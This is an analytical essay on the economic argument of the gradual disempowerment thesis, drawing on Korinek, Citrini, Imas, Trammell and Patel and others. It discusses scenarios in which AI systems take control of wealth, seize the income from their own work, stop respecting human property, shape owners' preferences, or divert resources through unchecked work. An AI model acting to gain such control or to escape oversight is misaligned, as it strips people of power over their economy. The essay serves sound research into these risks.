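# Could the economy stop serving human consumption? The economic claim in the gradual disempowerment thesis

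## What the claim says and how its authors argue for it

In a market economy, firms produce what someone will pay for. So far, people have held nearly all the money, directly or through the firms and governments that act for them, and most people have earned theirs by working. Production has therefore tended to serve human wants without anyone planning it. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that AI could undo this arrangement, and similar ones in politics and culture, through a long series of ordinary decisions. Its economic claim is that production could stop depending on what people want (decoupling, for short) while measured growth stayed high.

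Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud proposed the thesis in January 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They contrast gradual disempowerment with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers more often discuss. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a version that July as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view, and this one relies on reasoning about incentives rather than on experiments.

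"Gradual Disempowerment" treats the economy as one of three cases, alongside culture and the state. The authors argue that each system has served people because it could not run without them. They expect losses of human influence in one system to speed up losses in the others, since firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on swaying law and public opinion.

None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed this in a January 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that even if engineers align AI systems with particular people or groups, civilisation as a whole may head for outcomes that nobody wants, probably something like growth for its own sake.

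### Why production follows human wants today

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as their example. People want it and will pay for it, and the prospect of payment is enough to get growers, shippers and cafés to supply it, without any of them having to care whether anyone enjoys the drink. People also take part in the economy as workers. A firm that needs staff has to offer terms they will accept, and the staff then spend their wages on what they want, including coffee.

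Two American figures in the paper indicate how large the human part is. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work, has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The first figure is close to the 67.9% recorded for 2024 in *Shares of gross domestic product*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The claim of a century of stability is less well supported, because the series the authors cite, FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, begins only in 1950, at about 63%, and its 2023 value of about 57% is the lowest in the series.

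The two figures also moved in opposite directions between 1970 and 2023. The labour share in the FRED series fell by about eight percentage points, while consumer spending as a share of GDP rose by about seven. Households can evidently keep spending as the labour share falls, by drawing on capital income (income from owning things such as shares or land), government benefits or borrowing. This doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that wages and spending are less closely linked than the two round numbers suggest.

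Some human influence over the economy is deliberate, as when shoppers boycott a company or pay extra for goods they consider ethical, or when workers go on strike. Far more of it is unplanned, as when somebody switches to a cheaper phone or takes a job nearer home, and firms adjust. Both kinds of influence work because firms depend on people's labor and spending. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts a company that needs the boycotters' money. If AI removed that dependence, people would still have the right to strike and boycott, but doing so wouldn't achieve much.

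### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the economic argument goes as follows.

1. Firms produce for whoever can pay, so production follows purchasing power. This is empirical, and few economists would dispute it as a rough description.
2. Most people get their purchasing power from wages. This is empirical too, with the looseness just described.
3. AI systems become able to replace human work across nearly all tasks. This is assumed.
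4. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, household spending power then falls. This is partly an inference from premise 3 and partly an assumption about politics.
5. AI systems also take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. This is a forecast, and the argument assumes that it comes true widely.
6. Production therefore drifts away from what people want. This is the conclusion.

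The argument depends most on premise 3, which some economists who study advanced AI also assume. Restrepo (2025), in a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, models an economy in which computing power, or compute, can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output becomes linear in compute and labour, and wages settle at the cost of the compute needed to replicate a person's work.

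A simplified version of the arithmetic shows what follows. Let C be the amount of compute in the economy, L the number of workers, and k the amount of compute that could reproduce one worker's output. Labour's share of income is then

kL / (C + kL).

If C keeps growing while L and k stay constant, labor's share approaches zero. It is 1% when C = 99kL. But the wage, which is k times what one unit of compute earns, doesn't have to fall.

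So premise 4 contains two claims: people's earnings shrink relative to the whole economy, and people can buy less than before. The first follows fairly directly from premise 3, but the second doesn't follow without a further reason, for instance that better software keeps shrinking k, or that employers stop hiring people at any wage.

Duvenaud thinks employers may well stop hiring people. Economists usually reply with comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, their time has other uses, so employers still gain by leaving some work to people at some wage. Duvenaud accepted this in principle when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, but argued that transaction costs could outweigh the gain, because people are unreliable and a nuisance to manage. He said nobody wants to hire 12-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. That example is weak, because mills and mines employed many children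 until the law stopped them. His example of surgery is better. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that uses a human surgeon endangers the patient, and no wage is low enough to make up for that.

The political half of premise 4 is harder to assess. Governments already redistribute a good deal, and a very rich economy could afford to redistribute much more. But *Position* points out in its lay summary that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. People might also keep their spending power by owning the machines, which is the most common objection to the whole argument.

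### Why firms would make the switch

What AI can do and what firms use it for are separate matters, and Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives to connect them.

The argument starts with competitive pressure. A firm that keeps people in jobs that machines do better or more cheaply loses business to one that doesn't, whatever its managers would prefer. The lay summary of *Position* extends this to decision-makers at all levels, saying that those who resist the pressure to cut human involvement are eventually replaced by those who don't. The pressure should be strong in freight or software, and much weaker where customers want a person or where an employer has no rivals.

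The ease of copying AI increases the pressure. A skilled worker takes a couple of decades to raise and train, and can then do only one job at a time. A company with a capable AI system can run as many copies as it has hardware for. This also weakens the comparative-advantage reply, because the company can put AI on a minor task without taking it off more important work, as long as it pays to run another copy.

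Regulation also gives employers a reason to choose software over people. Employers of people face minimum wages, limits on hours, payroll taxes and rules on dismissal, and few of these have any counterpart for software. This looks like the easiest of the four incentives to change, since a legislature could tax machine work or ease the taxes and rules on human work without waiting for any technical advance.

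The last incentive can operate before AI is good at the job. If students, employers and governments expect machines to take over a profession, they have less reason to pay for years of training in it. Fewer people then train for it, which makes automation more attractive. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that there would be "no alpha in humans", using the investor's term for a return above the market's. Even a wrong forecast could do some of this damage.

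### Losing income and losing control of spending

Premises 2 to 4 are about income, while premise 5 is about who decides how money gets spent. If premise 5 is true, decoupling could happen even if premise 4 is false.

Suppose a translator loses her work to an AI system and finds no other job. She still controls her spending and buys what she wants, but with her income gone she buys so little that firms have no reason to study her tastes. Now suppose a retired engineer with a large portfolio lets an AI agent choose his investments, his insurer and his household suppliers. His income rises every year, but he gradually loses control of how it is used. He approves summaries that he barely reads, and the agent's habits come to determine where the money goes. Some of it goes to companies whose own AI systems choose their suppliers in the same way.

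The engineer's case needs one more assumption than the translator's. Delegated spending, where an AI system decides on purchases and investments for a person or firm, is harmless as long as the system chooses roughly what its client would have chosen. Wealthy people have used brokers and stewards on that understanding for centuries. Premise 5 supports the conclusion only if the system's choices drift from what the client would have chosen, and the client doesn't notice the drift or can't correct it. A sceptic can fairly say that a well-aligned agent would prevent both.

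Duvenaud answers that giving each person good advice doesn't fix the incentives they all face together. He gave 80,000 Hours the present-day example of clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and its makers know this, but anyone who makes longer educational videos instead loses audience. Giving every video maker a loyal AI assistant wouldn't change that market. The example shows that a market can settle on something its customers regret, but it falls far short of showing that most of an economy could.

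The two routes also need different remedies. A monthly government payment would restore the translator's influence as a buyer but would not help the engineer.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the outcome. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich.

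In the relative version of the claim, households' share of output could shrink even as they bought more. Household spending is now about 68% of American output. If output grew tenfold while household spending doubled, that share would fall to roughly 14%, and the average household would be buying twice as much as before. Duvenaud expects something like this at first. He told 80,000 Hours that the early period "probably looks really good for the average human", with most goods and services far cheaper, and that it might last a long time while the machine economy kept growing. Real hardship would come later, if at all, once people had to compete with machines for something scarce such as land or power.

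The thesis depends on who directs the output that people don't consume, and to what end. National accounts don't record that, so a small human consumption share (the part of total output that people use for their own ends) does not prove decoupling. American consumer spending fell to 48.4% of GDP in 1944, according to FRED, because an elected government had decided to fight a war. People may also consume little now because they are investing to consume more later.

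### The "ascended economy"

The idea is older than the 2025 paper, which cites *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, each time for sound commercial reasons. Later, an algorithm-run investment fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to similar companies. Such an economy would be growing by the usual measures even though it no longer served any people.

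He also offers a miniature version. One company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells to the other, and the pair could go on expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. (The economist Anton Korinek later modelled an economy of this general type.)

Alexander is not convinced by his own story, and his doubts are among the better objections to it. He argues that the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so a closed loop could form only by accident, because nobody has a reason to pay for one. Humans should likewise be "the stockholders of last resort", though he is unsure of this. He takes accumulated error most seriously as a way such an accident could happen. If a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and a consumer, and each layer supplies something slightly different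 from what its customers want, the hundredth may be very far from what the consumer wants. He also considers agents with preferences of their own, such as a charity hard-coded to value mathematics, and thinks they would matter only in proportion to the money they held.

The 2025 argument needs no accident, since the four incentives give firms ordinary reasons to shed workers and hand over decisions. It does not answer the point about stockholders, because a company without human staff or customers can still have human owners. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a scenario in which most human owners lose their economic role too. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots in places where the law allows it. In the scenario, fleets of robots enter the workforce in 2030 as legal persons, with pledges to give their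 earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and stock indices come to reflect industries in which robots serve robots. The decisive step is the legal one at the start, which lets the robots earn and spend their own money. By premise 1, firms will then produce for them as readily as for anyone else.

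## Whether an economy can run without human buyers

The most common objection to the decoupling claim is that if AI does the work and people lose their wages, there will be no one to buy the products. It assumes that firms that replace their workers also lose their customers, so growth without human consumption would soon stop for lack of buyers.

### Citrini's "ghost GDP"

The best-known recent version of the objection is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that the financial analysis firm Citrini Research published in February 2026 and wrote with Alap Shah. The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

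In the scenario, firms replace white-collar staff with AI, profits rise, and the firms spend the gains on more AI. The people they laid off buy less, so other firms lose sales and automate in turn to protect their margins. By mid-2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, reports that Citrini expects so much damage because white-collar workers hold about half of American jobs and account for roughly three-quarters of discretionary spending. Citrini uses the term "ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy", as quoted in InvestorPlace's *What If AI Working Is the Real Problem?*.

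Measured output can't literally lack a buyer, because statisticians count output when somebody buys it and treat unsold stock as investment by the firm that holds it. In Citrini's own story, firms spend their savings on AI, so the money circulates through chipmakers, builders and power companies, but not among the people who lost their jobs.

The trading firm Citadel Securities made roughly this point in its reply, which Frank Flight wrote. Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) relies on the identity

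output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports.

If output rises, something on the right-hand side must rise with it. Owners of capital spend a smaller part of each extra dollar than workers do, but firms can reinvest profits and governments can tax them. Flight concluded that a lasting slump would need much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and no limit on computing power, all at the same time. He also doubted that AI had begun replacing workers, since job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier.

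The identity between output and total spending rules out only a rise in output while total spending collapses. It doesn't rule out a slump, because both can fall together. Total spending also includes investment, which can rise when consumption doesn't. Flight's answer to Citrini therefore doesn't refute the decoupling claim. Flight even describes how decoupling could happen, if firms keep buying from one another while households matter less and less.

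The same gap appears in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen appeals to Say's Law, the principle that producing something generates the income to buy it. He adds that AI owners can't earn billions from abundant goods unless prices are low enough for most people to buy plenty of them, and asks where else the revenue would come from. This argument is persuasive for consumer goods, but if the goods are chips, power stations and robots, the revenue could come from other firms.

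### What a slump would take

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, tried to find conditions under which the objection would be right. Imas starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 of each per day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing, so total demand is 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of their capacity sits idle.

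His formal version has output Y determined by spending:

Y = b / (1 − m).

Here b is baseline spending, which doesn't depend on current income, and m is the share of each extra dollar that households spend, averaged over workers and owners. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With 60% of income going to labour, m is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives output of 100. If labour's share falls to 5%, m falls to 0.235, and output drops to about 52 even if cheaper goods raise baseline spending to 40.

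This version leaves out investment, so whatever owners don't spend is lost to the economy. When Imas adds investment, it has to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to cause that rise, output falls to about 37. He considers such a large rise unrealistic unless profitable projects become far more plentiful. But under the decoupling claim they would, because AI firms would keep finding uses for more machines.

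Imas himself thinks negative growth is unlikely, because people keep discovering new things to want and governments would probably act before output shrank. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said growth would turn negative only if the owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also didn't invest the rest. Patel found the second condition hard to believe in a world that had just built human-level AI and could profit from more data centres.

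Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy because people save too little. Young workers' savings pay for the next generation's machines, so when wages fall there is less to invest. In one simulation, national income rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the stock of physical capital falls by 65%. A higher saving rate prevents this, and so would owners reinvesting their profits, as the decoupling claim assumes they will.

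Decoupling is a different prediction from a slump, though the two could look alike to someone who has just lost a job. In a slump, factories stand idle for lack of orders, and a government can restart them by sending people money. Under decoupling, the factories are already busy with orders from other firms, so households that received money would have to bid output away from those firms.

### Korinek's economy of humans and machines

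Anton Korinek modelled this second possibility in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), years before Citrini's essay. Standard economic models treat people as agents who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects that receive investment and supply capital services. Korinek drops this distinction and treats both as entities that supply work and absorb resources. The resources a machine absorbs go to maintaining it, improving it or making more machines, and none of this requires the machine to be conscious.

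Output depends on human labour H, machine labour M, each adjusted for productivity, and a factor T that nobody can reproduce, such as land or energy:

Y = F(H, M, T).

All output goes to one group or the other. If Xₕ is what humans absorb and Xₘ is what machines absorb, then

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y.

Korinek then asks which combinations of human and machine populations such an economy could sustain indefinitely, and he calls the set of these combinations the absorption frontier. Unproductive machines compete with people for resources, so more of one means fewer of the other. The relation can become symbiotic if machines are productive enough, because adding machines then lets the economy support more people.

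This is because, in the two equations, people are left with F(H, M, T) minus what the machines absorb, so another machine leaves more for people only if it adds more to output than it uses up. Suppose a machine needs 2 units of upkeep a year. If it adds 5 units of output, 3 are left for people. But land and energy are limited, so each further machine tends to add less. Once there are so many machines that another adds only 1 unit, it leaves people with 1 unit less.

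The surplus also has to reach people. An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls the resources, whether through property or by force, and Korinek acknowledges that machines might accumulate more because they are more productive or more patient.

To get a machine-only economy, set the number of humans to zero. Human labour and human absorption both disappear, which leaves

Xₘ = F(0, M, T).

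An economy can run without human buyers if machines can produce something without human labour and that output covers their own upkeep and replacement. Nothing in the equations requires a human buyer. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". In a later lecture, he said the economy does not need human demand, but added that he didn't think people want such an economy.

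The model can't settle the dispute with Citrini, because it assumes that everything produced gets absorbed, which rules out a shortage of spending. It does show that machine absorption can balance the accounts as well as human consumption can. The model can't be used to judge how likely a machine-only economy is. That would depend on how far machines can replace people, and on how machines could come to command the output when people now own nearly everything.

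### What demand is worth

*An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong (cousin_it, 2026), argues against the intuition that production without consumers has no point, which may persist despite the equations. It points out that lions would gladly provide demand for any amount of food, but nobody sets up a business to feed them, because sellers want something in return and lions have little to give. An AI company can consume energy as a person consumes food, and can offer work in exchange, perhaps more work for the same resources.

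The post also disputes the idea that firms will need governments to pay people a basic income so that they have customers. Suppose the state taxes a robot manufacturer 100 and gives the money to households, which spend it all on the manufacturer's goods. The manufacturer gets its 100 back but has given up the goods, so it doesn't benefit from the arrangement, though there may be other good reasons for a basic income. The exception is a slump, when idle factories can meet the extra orders at little cost. In Imas's island example, output would have risen even if the buyers had been lions with money.

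cousin_it suggests growth as the purpose of such an economy. A company that owns land could use resources to make goods, sell them to other companies and buy more land with the proceeds. An owner who wants to expand would therefore have a reason to pay for the closed loop of steel and mining robots, though Scott Alexander doubted that anyone would. Patel similarly argues that selection will give firms and AI systems that put growth first a larger share of the economy, even if they start out rare.

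cousin_it goes further and calls such a world the most likely future. The argument for that is thin. It assumes that companies will be free to compete for territory "by economic and military means" while states do little to restrain them, and the post gives no reason to expect this.

### Growth with a shrinking human share

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much decoupling would differ from Citrini's crash. In it, output starts at 100 and grows 20% a year, while human consumption starts at 70, near the American share today, and grows 3% a year.

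| Year | Output | Human consumption | Human share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 5 | 249 | 81 | 33% |
| 10 | 619 | 94 | 15% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 126 | 3% |

After 20 years people consume about 81% more than at the start, and their consumption has not fallen in any year. But their share of output has dropped from 70% to about 3%. The size of that drop depends on how much faster output grows than human consumption. If output grew 5% a year instead, the human share would still be about 48% after 20 years.

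Like Korinek's model, the calculation has the weakness of treating output as a single substance that can become either a meal or a robot. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objected to this assumption in the conversation with Patel. One robot might become a hundred within a year, but if the price of a robot fell to a hundredth in that time, robots would make up no larger a share of the economy by value. Patel cited computing as a precedent. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet the economist Chad Jones has found that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. AI may be ending that pattern, since Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier. Still, a huge number of machines doesn't by itself imply a tiny human share of the economy.

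### Investment, ambition and machine consumption

Even a genuine fall to 3% wouldn't prove decoupling. One test is whether firms would change what they make if people wanted different things.

A new chip factory usually passes this test. Columbia Business School points out that GDP counts investment and consumption alike, although investment is only "a claim about tomorrow". The factory's chips might go to a data centre that designs medicines, which patients buy ten years later. If patients stopped wanting the medicines, orders would stop all along the supply chain, and nobody would build the next factory. The factory would fail the test if its chips mostly went to firms that design better chips for one another, because patients could then stop buying without affecting those firms' orders.

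Human owners might choose to reinvest nearly everything. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits for him to spend but prefers to have it build data centres. Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and so end up with most of the wealth. In the past, their heirs squandered it or their foundations gave it away, but that could happen less if people live longer. Imas replied that few people want wealth only for its own sake, though he conceded that a handful of exceptions might be enough.

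An economy devoted to one billionaire's plans for the moon would be very unequal, but it wouldn't be decoupled, because its output would change if he changed his mind. It would become decoupled if he no longer had a real choice. cousin_it expects competition to bring this about by forcing companies with a few humans in charge to behave just like fully automated ones. An owner who must reinvest or lose the company has little say over what it produces.

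The clearest case of demand without human buyers is an AI system that spends its own money on its own goals. Jan Kulveit raised this case in February 2026 while criticizing how economists model advanced AI. In standard models, profit is a means to consumption because it eventually reaches people who consume. Kulveit argued that if AI systems own capital and have their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too.

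Suppose an AI system buys servers and electricity to run more copies of itself. Under present rules, statisticians would record the servers as a company's investment and the electricity as a cost of production, which GDP doesn't count separately. If they recognised the system as a consumer, both purchases would count as consumption. The official consumption share could then stay at 70% while people accounted for 3%. Trammell had the same difficulty when Patel asked him how a self-copying spacecraft would show up in GDP, and Imas said it depended entirely on the accounting.

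The published consumption share could stay high even after an economy had fully decoupled, and it could fall a long way without that happening.

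## Whether owning the machines would keep people in charge

When a company replaces its staff with software, the money it saves on wages goes to its owners, who are either people or funds and governments that act for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how workers would lose their income but says much less about how owners would lose theirs. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, uses this gap to make the strongest objection to the economic claim.

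### The ownership objection

According to the notes, where workers' current income would go depends on whether AI systems earn wages. If they don't, all income is capital income, and human owners get it. If they do, companies can quickly build more computing power and run more copies, and competition among the copies may push wages down to the cost of running a copy. If wages stay above that level, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

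The step about competition is weaker than it looks, because low wages for each copy can still add up to a huge wage bill if there are billions of copies. In Korinek's terms, machine absorption could be large even if each machine absorbed little. But a copy that spends everything on servers and electricity has nothing left for goals of its own. Its money goes to whoever owns the data centres and power stations, so people still collect the surplus if they are the owners.

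The notes also find no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital. A business whose owner lets an AI run it unsupervised and only collects the profits can compete as well as one owned by its AI. The four incentives that Kulveit and his co-authors describe all concern who does the work and who makes the decisions, so they don't counter this point.

### A few very rich owners

If the objection is right, wealth would become extremely concentrated, and most people might not do well. Trammell and Patel work out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* how far this concentration could go. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that, without strong redistribution, inequality grows over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

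Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital and labour each made the other more productive. Extra capital was of limited use without more workers, just as a third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. So as the rich accumulated capital, returns on it fell and wages rose. In their view, once robots can replace workers, this correction disappears and capital's share of income rises towards 100%.

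People already hold capital far more unequally than they earn income. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It probably scores well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%. If shares were the only source of income and nobody redistributed it, the poorest half of Americans would receive about 1% of the total.

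Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich went on saving more than others, inequality would keep rising.

Such an economy would still serve some people's wants, though not most people's, like the one devoted to a billionaire's plans for the moon. Someone with no shares might not notice the difference between this and an economy that served no human wants, but it would matter for policy, because governments can tax or regulate human owners, and other people can try to persuade them.

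Concentration could also make a total loss of human control less likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the states that host them, and questions whether they would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. But if a thousand people owned everything, each would have a thousandth of the world economy to supervise and would have to delegate nearly all of that work.

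### Whether the human share could leak away

When the Industrial Revolution began, the landowning aristocracy held most of the capital and much of the political power, but it lost its dominance within a century or two. Beren Millidge argues that human owners of capital could lose their dominance too. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* endorsed this argument in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, and expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

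Much of the new wealth of the nineteenth century came from factories and railways, and newcomers built many of them. In principle, a landowner could have bought a share of every new venture, but no such investment was available. Index funds don't offer this today either, because they leave out most young private companies.

Landowners also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they couldn't charge its owner the full value of the land. The industrialist kept part of the gain and reinvested it. Shareholders are also at a disadvantage to managers, who know more about the company than they do. AI managers might know far more and work much faster.

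Even small losses of ownership add up if they continue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people begin with all the capital and lose 1% of what they hold to AI systems in each round of investment. After n rounds their share is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after about 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 230. A round need not last a year, and faster growth would probably make rounds shorter.

Now suppose governments also take back a fraction t of AI holdings each round and give it to people. If h is the human share and l is the fraction that leaks, next round's share is

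(1 − l)h + t(1 − h).

The share stops changing when the leak, lh, equals the tax, t(1 − h), which happens at

h = t / (t + l).

| Leak per round | Tax on AI holdings per round | Human share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 4% | 80% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% |

So a steady leak doesn't have to end in total loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a tax of half of AI income. If AI holdings earned 10% each round, the tax would take about 5% of them. With a 1% leak, people would keep a little over 80% of all capital, provided governments could find the income and collect the tax.

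The calculation assumes that people and AI systems reinvest at the same rate, an assumption that favours people. If human holdings grow by 10% a round because people spend part of their returns, while AI holdings grow by 20%, AI systems that start with 1% of capital overtake people after 53 rounds, even without any further leak. Trammell's argument that persistent savers end up with most of the wealth would apply even more strongly to an AI system that spent nothing on itself, if it could own property.

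Trammell and Patel give a reason to think AI systems couldn't take over human owners' wealth. New fortunes displace old ones today because founders and early employees own part of what they build. They argue that this turnover will end when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital, "owned and passed down". The history of the aristocracy fits this argument better than it fits Millidge's conclusion, because landowners lost ground to industrialists, who were people and could own factories, rather than to the machines. That precedent supports a forecast that some rich people will replace others, but AI systems could replace all of them only if something let AI systems keep the wealth that human owners lost.

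### Companies run by AI systems

A change in company law might do that. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. The purpose is accountability, because a court could trace an AI agent's actions to a human owner. The court could also take money from the A-corp itself, which would give the AI systems inside it a reason to obey the law.

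In principle, human ownership should keep wealth under human control. But Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, because an A-corp whose managers have conflicting goals will waste its resources and fail. An owner who disliked those goals could take out the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. If it was doing well, though, the owner might prefer to let the AI systems use some of the assets for their own ends, as a kind of salary. That would be the kind of commercial reason to let AI systems control wealth that *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* couldn't find.

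Arbel and colleagues respond to the gradual disempowerment thesis by asking what the alternative to A-corps would be. Without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps with less economic damage than taxes on people cause, since an AI system may not value leisure and so may not work less when taxed. Voters could also bar AI from critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they had a good record.

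All of this depends on voters keeping their power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state funded by AI profits would have little reason to represent voters, and listing the taxes a legislature could pass doesn't address that worry.

### Which taxes would still work

Whether AI systems control wealth also affects which taxes are useful. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes futures in which people control AI from futures in which AI systems keep the gains.

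If people stay in control and AI can do all essential work, software becomes abundant and the hardware it runs on is the scarce input. Capital, including computers and robots, then earns nearly all income. A tax on the use of AI models may reduce inequality for a while, but it matters less as software's share of income falls. Taxes on capital continue to work, as does "universal basic capital", under which everyone holds a share of the capital stock but can't sell it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a similar scheme, in which the state taxes AI, gives everyone money to invest and lets them spend only the interest.

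Taxing capital is hard if countries don't cooperate, and fast growth makes it harder. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a 100% return, it takes no more than a year.

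In the second kind of future, AI systems control the income from their own work, either because companies allow it under competitive pressure or because the systems seize control. If the systems respect human property, a human economy and an AI economy grow side by side. Growiec and colleagues expect the human economy to become a vanishing share of the total, while inequality among people may decline, so the Gini index could fall even as people are disempowered.

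The forecast of a vanishing human share assumes that people run their own capital with human labour and, at most, AI tools. If people could rent their machines to the faster economy or buy shares in it, their wealth would grow with it. The forecast therefore holds only if something blocks such investment or the AI systems save much more than people do.

According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lee Lockwood have shown that consumption taxes may also fail if AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax capital directly. No tax would help if AI systems stopped respecting human property altogether, but the survey of policies assumes that people avoid that outcome.

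### Secure property and stable wants

Kulveit (2026) criticizes economic models for generally taking property rights as given. A property right is often just an entry in a database that a state or company maintains, and its value depends on somebody enforcing it. If AI systems do the policing and keep the records, human ownership lasts only as long as those systems uphold it.

The models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with parents. The child has real wishes, but the parents can change many of them, often just by explaining something or suggesting an alternative. An owner in this position could keep all her legal rights and still want only what AI systems had led her to want. Production would still follow her wishes, but that wouldn't show that she was in charge.

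Trammell and Patel ask what follows if Piketty's model describes a world of capital-driven growth, but they make no claim about when that world will arrive. They think power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. AI may spread that ability widely, which might preserve ordinary people's power. In a comment, the *Gradual Disempowerment* author replies that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state might even see a large human population as a danger.

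Other economists defend simple models as a way to keep a complicated argument in order. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) writes that he kept losing track of the essay's many parts, from how fast equipment wears out to who really pays a tax. Elsewhere he has admitted that he has no good intuition about the very distant future, so he thinks it is reasonable to start from the basics.

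That is a fair defence of the method. A model that assumes secure property rights can show how unequal human owners would become, but it can't be evidence that they would remain owners.

### Keeping the title and losing control

Managers can deprive owners of the use of their wealth without taking legal title to it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this as a problem of checking work. The cost of having AI agents do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time and experience. Companies therefore have reason to use more and more AI work that nobody has properly checked.

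In simplified notation, the resources that this work diverts are

X = (1 − a)(1 − v)L.

L is the amount of AI work, v is the share of it that people can verify, and a measures how closely the agents' aims match human intent, from 0 to 1. The capital stock K then changes by

Y − C − X − δK,

where Y is output, C is human consumption and δK is wear and tear. In a standard growth model, whatever people don't consume goes into capital. Here, unverified agents take part of it first.

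Suppose there are 100 units of AI work, people can verify 60% of it, and a is 0.9. The loss is 4 units. If AI work grows to 1,000 units and people can verify only 20%, the loss is 80, even though the agents are as aligned as before. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to get harder, because companies that automate junior jobs stop training the experts who could check the work. An AI checker may miss the same errors as the system that did the work, even if it looks cheaper than human checking.

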